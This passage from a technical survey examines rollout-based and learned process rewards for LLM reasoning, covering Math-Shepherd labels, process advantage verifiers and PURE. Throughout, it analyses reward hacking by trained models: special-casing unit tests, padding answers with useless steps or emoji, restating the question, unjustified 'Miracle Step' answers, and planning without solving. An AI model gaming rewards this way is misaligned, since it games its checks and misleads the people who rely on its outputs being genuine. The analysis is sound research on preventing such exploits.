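The researchers in this section compared accuracy, task success, training speed and the quality of value estimates, but none of their experiments measured reward hacking. Sullivan and Koller describe step rewards from rollouts as less open to hacking than learned ones, and the PROVER researchers cite the exploitation of learned evaluators as a reason to use rollouts. The argument is plausible, because a step has a higher true rollout value only if it makes the verifier's reward more likely. But rollouts offer no protection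 if the verifier rewards the wrong thing.

Two of the set-ups could have provided some evidence of reward hacking. In the SRPO programming experiment, the researchers trained the model on some of each problem's tests and evaluated it on the rest. Special-casing would raise the pass rate on the training tests without a matching rise on the others, so comparing the two rates for SRPO and GRPO would show whether restarts encourage it. Wen and colleagues gave their judge a reference solution and marking scheme during evaluation but not during training. Scoring the same proofs with and without these materials would show whether the model had learned to write proofs that the judge accepts only when it lacks them.

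## Math-Shepherd and the errors in labels made from rollouts

VinePPO needs new rollouts for every answer it trains on. A trainer can save computation by running rollouts once, on a fixed collection of answers, and training a process reward model to predict the results. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for mathematics instead of paying people to mark each step. Some of the labels made from rollouts disagree with human judgments of the same steps, and researchers dispute whether all of these disagreements are errors.

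### Soft and hard labels

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. For each step, a completing policy writes $K$ continuations and a program checks their final answers, which gives rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ of 1 or 0. The label has two forms:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_k R_k.$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, which is the same Monte Carlo estimate of value that VinePPO uses. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. With two successes in eight, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

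Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using eight continuations per step from LLemma-7B, a language model for mathematics. They trained the process reward model on the hard labels because yes-or-no labels fit an ordinary language-model training set-up. They then used it to give a reward after every step during PPO. This improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. PPO with a learned model that scored only whole answers reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent. They did not test PPO rewarded directly by the answer check.

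The process reward model became less useful as the policy improved. Before PPO, using it to pick the best of 256 answers gave correct answers to 37.3 percent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1 percent for a majority vote. After PPO, the figures were 41.1 percent with the reward model and 42.3 percent for the majority vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy. Its labels also describe what LLemma-7B could achieve from each prefix, which may differ from what the trained policy could.

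### The optimism of the hard label

If each continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 is

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

With eight rollouts, a step with a 10 percent chance of success is labelled good 57 percent of the time, and a step with a 30 percent chance is labelled good 94 percent of the time. More rollouts make this worse, because any step with a non-zero chance of success will eventually produce a successful rollout. The average hard label is the step's value under a policy that attempts to complete the solution $K$ times, where $K$ is the number of rollouts, and keeps the best attempt.

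Wang and colleagues saw this drop in accuracy when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completing policy, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 percent of the time at $K = 4$, but less often at higher $K$. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as $K$ increased. Even so, process reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

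The formula suggests that the hard label exaggerates the value of a rare reward hack, although Wang and colleagues did not test this inference. Suppose a step leaves no honest way to finish a programming task, but the model special-cases the tests in 10 percent of its continuations. The step would be labeled good 57 percent of the time. Greedy completion would miss the hack, as in the coding task.

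The exaggeration can create an incentive to hack if a trainer adds up the labels along an answer. Suppose a model can choose between two routes of three steps each. On the hacking route, it special-cases the tests at the last step with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. On the honest route, the middle step is right with probability 0.15, and if it is right, success is certain. If the process reward model reproduces the average hard label at $K = 8$, the rewards are as follows.

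| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| Honest | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.03 |

The honest route scores higher under the verifier alone because it succeeds more often, but the hack scores higher when the hard labels are summed. Soft labels would add up to 0.30 for the hack and 0.45 for the honest route. Rewarding each step with the *change* in the hard label would also rank the honest route higher, because the changes add up to the final result minus a constant.

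### Rollouts, a judge model and people compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team found that their own rollout-trained models were poor at locating mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), they then compared three sources of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step, then had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge the steps of the same solutions. For human labels, they used PRM800K, a smaller public dataset with different solutions.

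They tested the resulting process reward models in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer is checked. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions, and for each one the model must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without errors.

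| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2 percent, beat all three. The ProcessBench differences are much larger and depend on how hard the problems are. Rollout labels gave the best F1 on GSM8K, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, which contains Olympiad-level problems, the model trained on rollout labels located the error in 12.1 percent of flawed solutions, compared with 29.8 percent for the model trained on human labels.

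Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model that gives these solutions low scores does well on ProcessBench but may lose points in best-of-8 selection. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, human annotators found wrong steps in 3.5 percent of the correct-answer solutions from GSM8K and 51.8 percent of those from Omni-MATH. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted individual steps and found that 18.2 percent of the steps in correct-answer responses were wrong and 49.9 percent of the steps in wrong-answer responses were correct.

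These solutions matter most for reward hacking because the final-answer check rewards them despite their bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on them separately. A model trained on the original Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 38.2 percent for the model trained on human labels.

Although the hard label tends to overrate steps, it worked best when a single success was enough to label a step good. When Zhang and colleagues required more successes out of eight rollouts, both test results got worse, probably because many sound steps in hard problems have a low chance of success. If that chance is 10 percent per rollout, requiring two successes would label the step good only 19 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when one is enough. The count of successes cannot distinguish a sound but difficult step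 from a wrong step that the model sometimes repairs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined rollouts with the judge, keeping only solutions for which both methods put the first error at the same step. The filtered set contained about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions and matched the judge's ProcessBench results. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat the majority vote in best-of-8 selection. It still had the strongest overall ProcessBench result in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), while a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very poorly.

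### Repaired mistakes and failures after sound steps

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in rollout labels. A wrong step gets a *false positive* label when the policy completing the solution later corrects the mistake, and a correct step gets a *false negative* label when the policy then fails to reach the right answer.

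To reduce false positives, a second language model reads every successful rollout. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The table shows the accuracy of hard labels, measured against human labels from PRM800K, before and after this change.

| Model writing the rollouts | Rollouts alone (%) | With 7B judge (%) | With 14B judge (%) |
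|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 | 66.7 | 67.2 |

Larger models did not give more accurate labels, which fits the explanation that capable models repair more mistakes. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the labels' F1 score rose by between 3.3 and 16.4 points, but the corrected labels still differ from human labels on about three steps in ten. The method discounts only explicit repairs, so a rollout that drops a wrong result without mentioning the error and continues with the right one still counts as a success.

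To correct the remaining errors, which are mostly false negatives, Xie and colleagues train the process reward model in several rounds and replace labels that differ strongly from its predictions with those predictions. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after discounting repairs and 57.4 after the extra rounds. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5 to 74.7 and then 75.9 percent, so better error detection need not reduce accuracy on final answers.

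*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) links both kinds of error to how often the completing policy solves the problem from scratch. A policy that rarely solves it tends to fail even after sound steps, so the labels place the first error too early. If a capable model usually solves the problem, it often recovers from mistakes, and the labels place the first error too late.

SCAN keeps problems that the completing policy usually solves. Near the first apparent error, it also divides a step's success rate by the success rate from the bare prompt and caps the result at 1. In the pen problem, the prompt's value is 0.216, and the values after the three correct steps are 0.36, 0.6 and 1. The division would turn all three into 1 and leave every wrong step at 0, so the results would be closer to labels for correctness than to chances of success.

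On ProcessBench solutions, SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2 to 19.1 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8 to 29.4 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of this reduction presumably comes from leaving out problems that are hard to label. Without help from a stronger judge, the best SCAN model reached a ProcessBench F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K.

If the completing policy usually solves the problem, SCAN still accepts every step of a solution whose final answer is right. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes inside such solutions go undetected. In a small test, their model caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical ones.

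### Correctness or chance of success

Whether a repaired mistake should count as a labelling error depends on what the label is for. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and treats every later prefix as wrong too. Xie and colleagues also regard correctness as a property of the reasoning itself, so it shouldn't depend on which model completes the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues distinguish process reward models, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict later success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the term "process reward model" for both.

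Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should improve the final outcome. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, and penalising them could make it less likely to succeed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) takes a similar view and rewards each stretch of reasoning with the change in the trained policy's own success rate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also aims to predict the chance of success, but treats the number of successful rollouts as a noisy count instead of taking the share that succeed as the exact chance.

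Setlur and colleagues are right that correctness is not the relevant quantity for the policy gradient. Suppose a stronger model writes "72 − 15 = 67" in the pen problem, then notices the slip and reaches 19 in half of its rollouts. The value of that prefix is 0.5, which is what a trainer needs to increase the average verifier reward, but someone who wants each line of the solution to be valid needs a label of 0.

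The hard label is wrong for both purposes here because it marks the step good 99.6 percent of the time. Setlur and colleagues' argument therefore supports soft labels more than the hard labels that Math-Shepherd trained on. The argument also applies to false negatives. If the trained policy really does fail after a sound step, a low value is accurate for that policy, although it may be wrong for a better one.

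The ProcessBench results can't show which labels are better for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did not explore how best to use their models in reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues tested theirs only for selecting answers. Zhang and colleagues also accept that value models are well suited to search, because a correct step may still not help reach the answer.

Some developers do train for valid reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model as a verifier that finds flaws in proofs, and uses it to reward another model's proofs. The verifier sometimes reported flaws that did not exist, so the developers added a check on its criticisms.

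### What gets past a final-answer check

Any flaw in the answer checker carries over into chance-of-success labels, because a rollout counts as a success whenever the checker accepts its answer. Some flaws are programming bugs; *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent when it read $a^2$. Such a checker could accept $a$ when the correct answer is $a^2$, and rollouts would then give full credit to steps that lead to $a$. A judge that assesses whether each step is correct might still flag the wrong step, since it does not rely on the checker.

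A model can also reach a correct answer after unsound reasoning without visibly correcting the error. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on final answers alone. The model sometimes abandoned a failing derivation and wrote down the right answer with no justification, which they call a Miracle Step.

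The model may have memorised some answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely attempts included the right answer for 83 percent of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 percent of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This difference supports the memorisation explanation, but it is only a correlation.

A memorised answer would badly distort rollout labels, because the model could produce it after almost any prefix and wrong steps would get high values. The correction by Xie and colleagues would miss many of these cases because no later step explicitly revises the mistake. The values would still be accurate estimates of the verifier's reward.

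Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a model that scores the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, an increase they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and judged most of the results, but a human check found that it did not favour the rubric-trained model.

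Judging steps by correctness also has weaknesses. A learned scorer can reward fluent but incorrect reasoning (*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and a policy can learn to exploit this. Valid steps may also contribute nothing to the solution.

A hack can consist entirely of valid steps. In the coding task, a model might write that the test file expects 13 for the input 7, and that the program must therefore return 13 for that input to pass. Both statements are true, so a judge that checks only the logic could approve them. To reject the hack, the judge would also need to know that the program is supposed to work on inputs outside the test file.

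## Process advantage verifiers and the choice of who completes the answer

The value estimated for a step from rollouts depends on which model completes the answer. Setlur and colleagues reward each step with its advantage under a second policy, which they call the *prover*, and add this bonus to the outcome reward. They argue that the prover should not be the policy being trained.

### A bonus for progress

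With $\pi$ for the trained policy, $\mu$ for the prover and $\alpha$ for the weight of the bonus, the credit for a step is

$$w_t = V^{\pi}(s_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(a_t).$$

The first term is the trained policy's own chance of success after the step. The second is how much the step changes the prover's chance. Running the prover from every prefix during training would take a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues train a language model, called a *process advantage verifier* (PAV), to predict the prover's chance of success.

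Suppose the trained policy is its own prover. The credit then becomes

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) + \alpha A^{\pi}(a_t) = (1+\alpha)\,V^{\pi}(s_t) - \alpha V^{\pi}(s_{t-1}).$$

The last term is a baseline, so it drops out of the average update. This leaves the outcome-only update multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which amounts to a larger step size. The equivalence holds for exact values and average updates. Self-estimated advantages can still be useful, since VinePPO got better results by using them to reduce noise.

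A very weak prover adds almost nothing because it usually fails whichever step it continues from. If it gets each step of the pen problem right with probability 0.05, its value is 0.0025 after a correct first step and 0 after a wrong one. If that probability is 0.6, the gap between the two values is 0.36. A very strong prover may notice and repair the mistake. If it succeeds with probability 0.99 after the correct step and 0.97 after the wrong one, the gap shrinks to 0.02. The difficulty with strong provers is this ability to recover, since a prover that made no mistakes of its own but never repaired earlier ones would separate the two steps perfectly.

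A simple way to adjust the strength is to let a model attempt each completion $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $v$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-v)^K$, which is also the average of Math-Shepherd's hard label. The gap between two steps with values of 0.1 and 0.2 changes with $K$ as follows.

| Attempts per completion | Value after worse step | Value after better step | Gap |
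|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover must distinguish the trained policy's steps without ranking them too differently from the trained policy's own values. They support this with a theorem, which says that a small update improves the policy by at least the variance of the prover's advantages plus the average product $A^{\pi}A^{\mu}$, up to constants. The published proof appears to lose a minus sign on the way to this bound. Expanding the same update directly, with step size $\eta$, gives an improvement of about

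$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(A^{\pi})^2 + \alpha A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\right].$$

The prover's variance does not appear, so only the agreement between the two policies' advantages helps immediately. If the trained policy almost always fails whatever step it takes, its own advantages are close to zero and no prover can improve it much in one update. The bonus can still help over many updates by leading the policy to promising prefixes often enough for it to learn to finish from them.

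### Planted sequences and Gemma models

In a toy experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a small network to write sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. The network earned a reward of 1 if the sequence contained a hidden run of five tokens and 0 otherwise. The prover was a simple program that favoured the next token of the hidden run, with an adjustable strength. The network began as an imitation of a policy with strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100 percent success in 350 iterations, while outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped.

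The comparison makes the bonus look better than it should, because this prover has access to the hidden run and its advantages reveal each correct token. The values were also nearly exact, because they were averaged over more than 100 rollouts.

Setlur and colleagues did not give the prover the answers in their experiments with Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. They fine-tuned versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. For each version, they collected more than 300,000 prefixes, estimated the value of each from about 20 rollouts, and trained a 9-billion-parameter PAV on these estimates. They first used the PAVs for beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. This was 8 to 10 percent more accurate than sampling complete answers and using a learned outcome model to choose one.

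In these searches, a prover that kept the best of four attempts gave the 2-billion-parameter model better results than one that kept the best of two or 32. The largest model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than with itself as prover.

In reinforcement learning, the provers were the original fine-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Adding the bonus improved the two trained models by 11 and 15 percent over their starting points, which was more than 7 percent better than outcome reward alone. The smaller model also needed only about a sixth of the samples to match the accuracy it reached with outcome reward alone. The weaker prover worked best for both trained models, although they surpassed it within a few updates. The bonus had a weight $\alpha$ of 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one, so it counted several times as much as the outcome reward.

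A later attempt to use the method on another task failed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, wrote their own implementation because no official code was available. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes, a task it never solved before training. VinePPO learned nothing because every rollout failed, which made every estimated advantage zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers, built from models that solved about 65 and 85 percent of the graphs. These gave non-zero advantages for 50 to 60 percent of steps, but the trained model still solved no graphs and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words.

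Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the trained policy. The provers may also have been too strong. Prakash and Buvanesh label them best-of-4, and if each attempt succeeds 65 percent of the time, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed almost 99 percent of the time. When easier graphs were mixed into the training data, the policy learned to solve the task with outcome reward alone.

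### Models that rephrased the question

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's value after each step instead of its advantage, and the model learned to exploit this by beginning every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and restating the question in capital letters. A strong prover usually solves a problem whether or not someone has restated it, so the empty step received a high value. Similar behaviour appeared across several training runs.

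The main text of their paper says these models only rephrase the question and fail to solve it. The models do slightly more in the four samples in its appendix. In each, the model restates the question, names or hints at a method, and then stops or jumps to an answer. In one sample, the model correctly gives $5n+10$ as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at $n$. In another, it has to find the number of four-person committees in a club of 25, and it sets up the right formula but gets the arithmetic wrong.

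According to Setlur and colleagues, training got stuck before finding solutions with higher rewards, and they attribute this to noise. The advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it. The subtracted value is a baseline, so the two rewards would be equivalent if updates were exact and covered all possible steps. In a real run, training uses only the steps the model samples. If the prover's value is 0.95 after every opening, rewarding the value makes whichever opening the model sampled more likely, while the advantage is 0 for all of them.

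This explanation may be incomplete, because the training also used a learned baseline, which should have removed most of the constant 0.95. The exploit would be easier to explain if the trainer added up the values along an answer, because every extra step would then earn more reward.

### Harmless steps that collect value

Suppose a prover solves the pen problem with probability 0.9 from the bare prompt and from any error-free prefix. A step that restates the question leaves the prover's value at 0.9. The value of a finished answer is its actual reward.

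| Answer | Sum of values after each step | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct steps | 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten restatements, then three correct steps | 9 + 2.8 = 11.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten restatements, then a wrong answer | 9 + 0 = 9 | −0.9 |

If the values are summed, a padded wrong answer gets more than three times the reward of a short correct one. It still gets more if each correct answer receives an extra outcome reward of 1. If the advantages are summed instead, the total depends only on whether the final answer is right, because each restatement has an advantage of 0.

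Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen with a learned process reward model in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained the reward model on labels made by Math-Shepherd's method, then used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum of the reward model's step scores plus a reward for the correct answer. The Qwen model learned to write long series of useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one published example, such steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the answer's total still reached 146.42. The Qwen model was less accurate than when trained with the correctness reward alone.

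The answer check did not reward these extra steps, so summing the step scores created the exploit. Gao and colleagues removed the incentive by taking the difference between adjacent scores, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the model adds. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still lists meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

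### What the theory guarantees

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the reward for each step is its advantage under a fixed completing policy $\mu$, the policy that earns the highest total is also the best policy under the original reward. They also prove that if the reward is instead the value after each step, the policy with the highest total can lose at least one third of the achievable reward.

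The first proof uses the performance-difference lemma, by which a policy's average summed advantage equals its average reward minus that of $\mu$, the policy that completes the answer. Since $\mu$'s average reward is fixed, maximising the average summed advantage also maximises the average reward. This holds whether $\mu$ is weak, strong or deterministic. With a learned approximation of the advantage, the possible loss in reward grows with the approximation error, the length of the answer and how poorly the training data cover the steps that policies might take.

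For the second result, Jia and colleagues construct a task with two successive choices. The first is whether to go left or right. The second earns 1 or 0 on the left, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The best policy goes left and earns 1. The completing policy also goes left but always makes the worse second choice, so under that policy the left side has a value of 0 and the right side has a value of 1/2.

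| Route, with the better second choice | Actual reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Summed values are higher for the right-hand route, which loses one third of the reward. Summed advantages equal the actual rewards here because the completing policy earns 0 from the starting state.

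Jia and colleagues present the first theorem as a guarantee for the approach in *Rewarding Progress*, but it covers only summed advantages. The update that Setlur and colleagues write down gives each step its own bonus and leaves out the bonuses that follow. In the example, going right has an immediate advantage of 1/2 and going left has 0. Suppose the trained policy already makes the better second choice on both sides. The difference in credit between left and right is then

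$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \alpha\left(0-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

For any $\alpha$ above 2/3, the update pushes the policy towards the worse route, and the Gemma experiments used $\alpha$ values of 3 and 5. The Gemma models still improved, so their provers presumably agreed with them much better than the completing policy in this example would.

### A greedy copy as the prover

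None of these experiments used greedy completion in reinforcement learning, so the claims below about it are inferences. The closest published method, from *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), interrupts a model's reasoning, tells the model that time is up and makes it answer at once. The bonus for the latest stretch of reasoning is the change in the accuracy of these forced answers. The same network writes the reasoning and the forced answers, but according to a footnote in the paper, these are "distinct policies with different trajectory distributions".

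Greedy decoding also turns the network into a different policy, so the equivalence result no longer holds and a greedy bonus can change the direction of the average update. In the variant of the coding task where special-casing takes two choices, the sampled values slightly discourage reading the tests (−0.045), while the greedy values strongly encourage it (+1). Any bonus weight above 0.045 reverses the update.

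Greedy values separate steps sharply, as a good prover should, but they can rank steps in the wrong order, as with the fork and the three-choice chain. The value under a best-of-$K$ prover built from the trained policy's own samples always rises with the sampled value, so this prover can widen or narrow the gap between two steps but can't reverse their order.

If the trainer sums the greedy advantages along each answer, the first theorem of Jia and colleagues applies, and the best policy under the verifier stays the best. This gives limited protection against hacking, because a policy that always special-cases the tests and one that always solves the task honestly both earn a proxy reward of 1, so both are best policies. The theorem does not determine which one training will reach.

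A prover that can hack from *any* prefix instead shrinks the difference in value between good and bad steps. Suppose it special-cases the tests with probability $c$ wherever it starts, and otherwise tries to finish honestly. Its honest attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 after a good step and always fails after a bad one. The difference in value between the two steps is then $0.6(1-c)$, which falls from 0.6 without hacking to 0.03 when $c = 0.95$. With greedy completion, the difference is zero once the hack is the most probable continuation from every prefix, because every prefix then has a value of 1.

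The bonus then no longer favours sound reasoning, but it doesn't favour any particular step towards the hack either. The trained policy's outcome reward can still separate good steps from bad ones if only the prover hacks, but it cannot if the policy hacks just as reliably.

A prover that hacks from only some prefixes is more dangerous. Suppose that after reading the tests, the trained policy special-cases them with probability 0.10, while a separate prover does so with probability 0.90. After designing an algorithm, both solve the task honestly with probability 0.49. The outcome reward then discourages reading the tests by 0.39, but the prover's bonus encourages it by $0.41\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, the prover's hacking produces a net push of 0.84 towards reading the tests, even though the trained policy rarely hacks.

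Forced answers may also reward a model for getting into bad positions and then recovering. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the forced-answer method does this, describing its bonus as the final reward minus the value at the start of each stretch. Whether it does depends on how the trainer assigns the bonuses. If each stretch receives only its own bonus, the value at its start is a baseline and a detour gains nothing extra on average. If the trainer adds up the bonuses over the whole answer, a correct answer whose stretches start at values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 receives 1.5, while one whose stretches start at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 receives 2.3.

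Ai and colleagues counted how often the value fell from one stretch to the next while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the forced-answer method, the number of drops became erratic and spiked late in training. With their own method, which rewards changes in value and penalises long stretches, it declined steadily. The spikes fit the detour explanation, but instability in training could also have caused them.

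### When the prover changes during training

Setlur and colleagues kept their provers fixed. They expected that updating the prover during training would increase the gains, but did not test this. Greedy self-completion updates the prover automatically, because the prover is a greedy copy of the policy being trained.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a trainer can add a reward equal to the change in any fixed function of the state without changing the best policy. This is *potential-based reward shaping*, and the function is the *potential*. A prover's value can serve as the potential.

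Recent papers disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko as proof that the standard guarantee still holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the guarantee does not directly apply when the potential and the policy change together.

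Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, explain part of the disagreement. In their reading, Devlin and Kudenko's potential changes from one time step to the next within the task, and not from one training update to the next. They study the second case, using the learner's current value estimate, multiplied by a scale $\eta$, as the potential. Their proof of convergence requires

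$$-1 < \eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma$ = 0.99 the upper limit is about 0.005, and without discounting, as is usual for language-model answers, no positive scale qualifies. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. On a set of Atari video games, a scale of about 2 worked best overall.

That proof concerns algorithms that learn values from their own earlier estimates. In policy-gradient training on complete answers, the intermediate values cancel within an answer if a single frozen copy of the model scores all its prefixes, even though the next batch will use another copy. Summed credit therefore still pushes the model towards higher verifier reward in every update. With immediate credit the values don't cancel, so the steps it favours can change whenever the greedy completion changes.

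The cancellation fails if different copies score the same answer. Suppose a newer copy supplies the value after each step, an older copy supplies the value before the next step, and the newer copy's values are 0.3 higher. Each boundary between steps then adds 0.3 to the total, so padding the answer with extra steps again raises the total. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending, and this warning would apply here too.

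In a finite task, the potential of the last prefix must be zero, or the trainer must replace it with the actual reward, as in this section's advantages. If a response hits the token limit and the trainer keeps the prover's estimate of, say, 0.9 as the final value, the model can get almost full credit for stopping at a promising point without giving a final answer.

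## PURE and the exploitation of learned process rewards

When a trained process reward model, rather than rollouts, scores the steps, the policy can learn to write text that the reward model overrates. PURE is a useful comparison because *Stop Summation*, which introduced the method, traces each observed exploit to a cause.

PURE trained its scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for step correctness. The scorer's F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors, was good for the time. PURE then used the scorer to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. A double line break marks the end of each step, and the scorer gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong.

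### Planning without solving

The usual rule credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ in an answer of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i.$$

PURE instead values an answer by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, then

$$G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

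Steps before the worst one get the same score because they led to it, and later steps get zero because they can't change the minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then adds up the results as usual.

Suppose a wrong answer to the pen problem has two planning steps, followed by a wrong calculation and a conclusion based on it. Before any baseline is applied, the credits are as follows.

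| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, although the answer is wrong. The same thing happened in a real training example from the PURE paper, a nine-step incorrect answer. Its three planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps received negative credit. Models trained this way learned to plan and then stop. One answer to a trigonometry problem has seven titled steps that recommend various identities but never calculates the result.

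The minimum discourages every step up to the mistake, much as a final-answer check would. It also removes the reward for padding, but it has its own weakness when we compare whole answers.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer above | 0.9, 0.9, −0.6, −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Two planning steps only | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Ten planning steps only | 0.9 each | 9.0 | 0.9 |
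| Complete correct answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Adding a step can never raise the minimum step score. A plan with no solution therefore scores at least as well as the same plan followed by a correct solution, and it scores better if any solution step gets a lower score than every step of the plan.

### One long step, and replies with no solution

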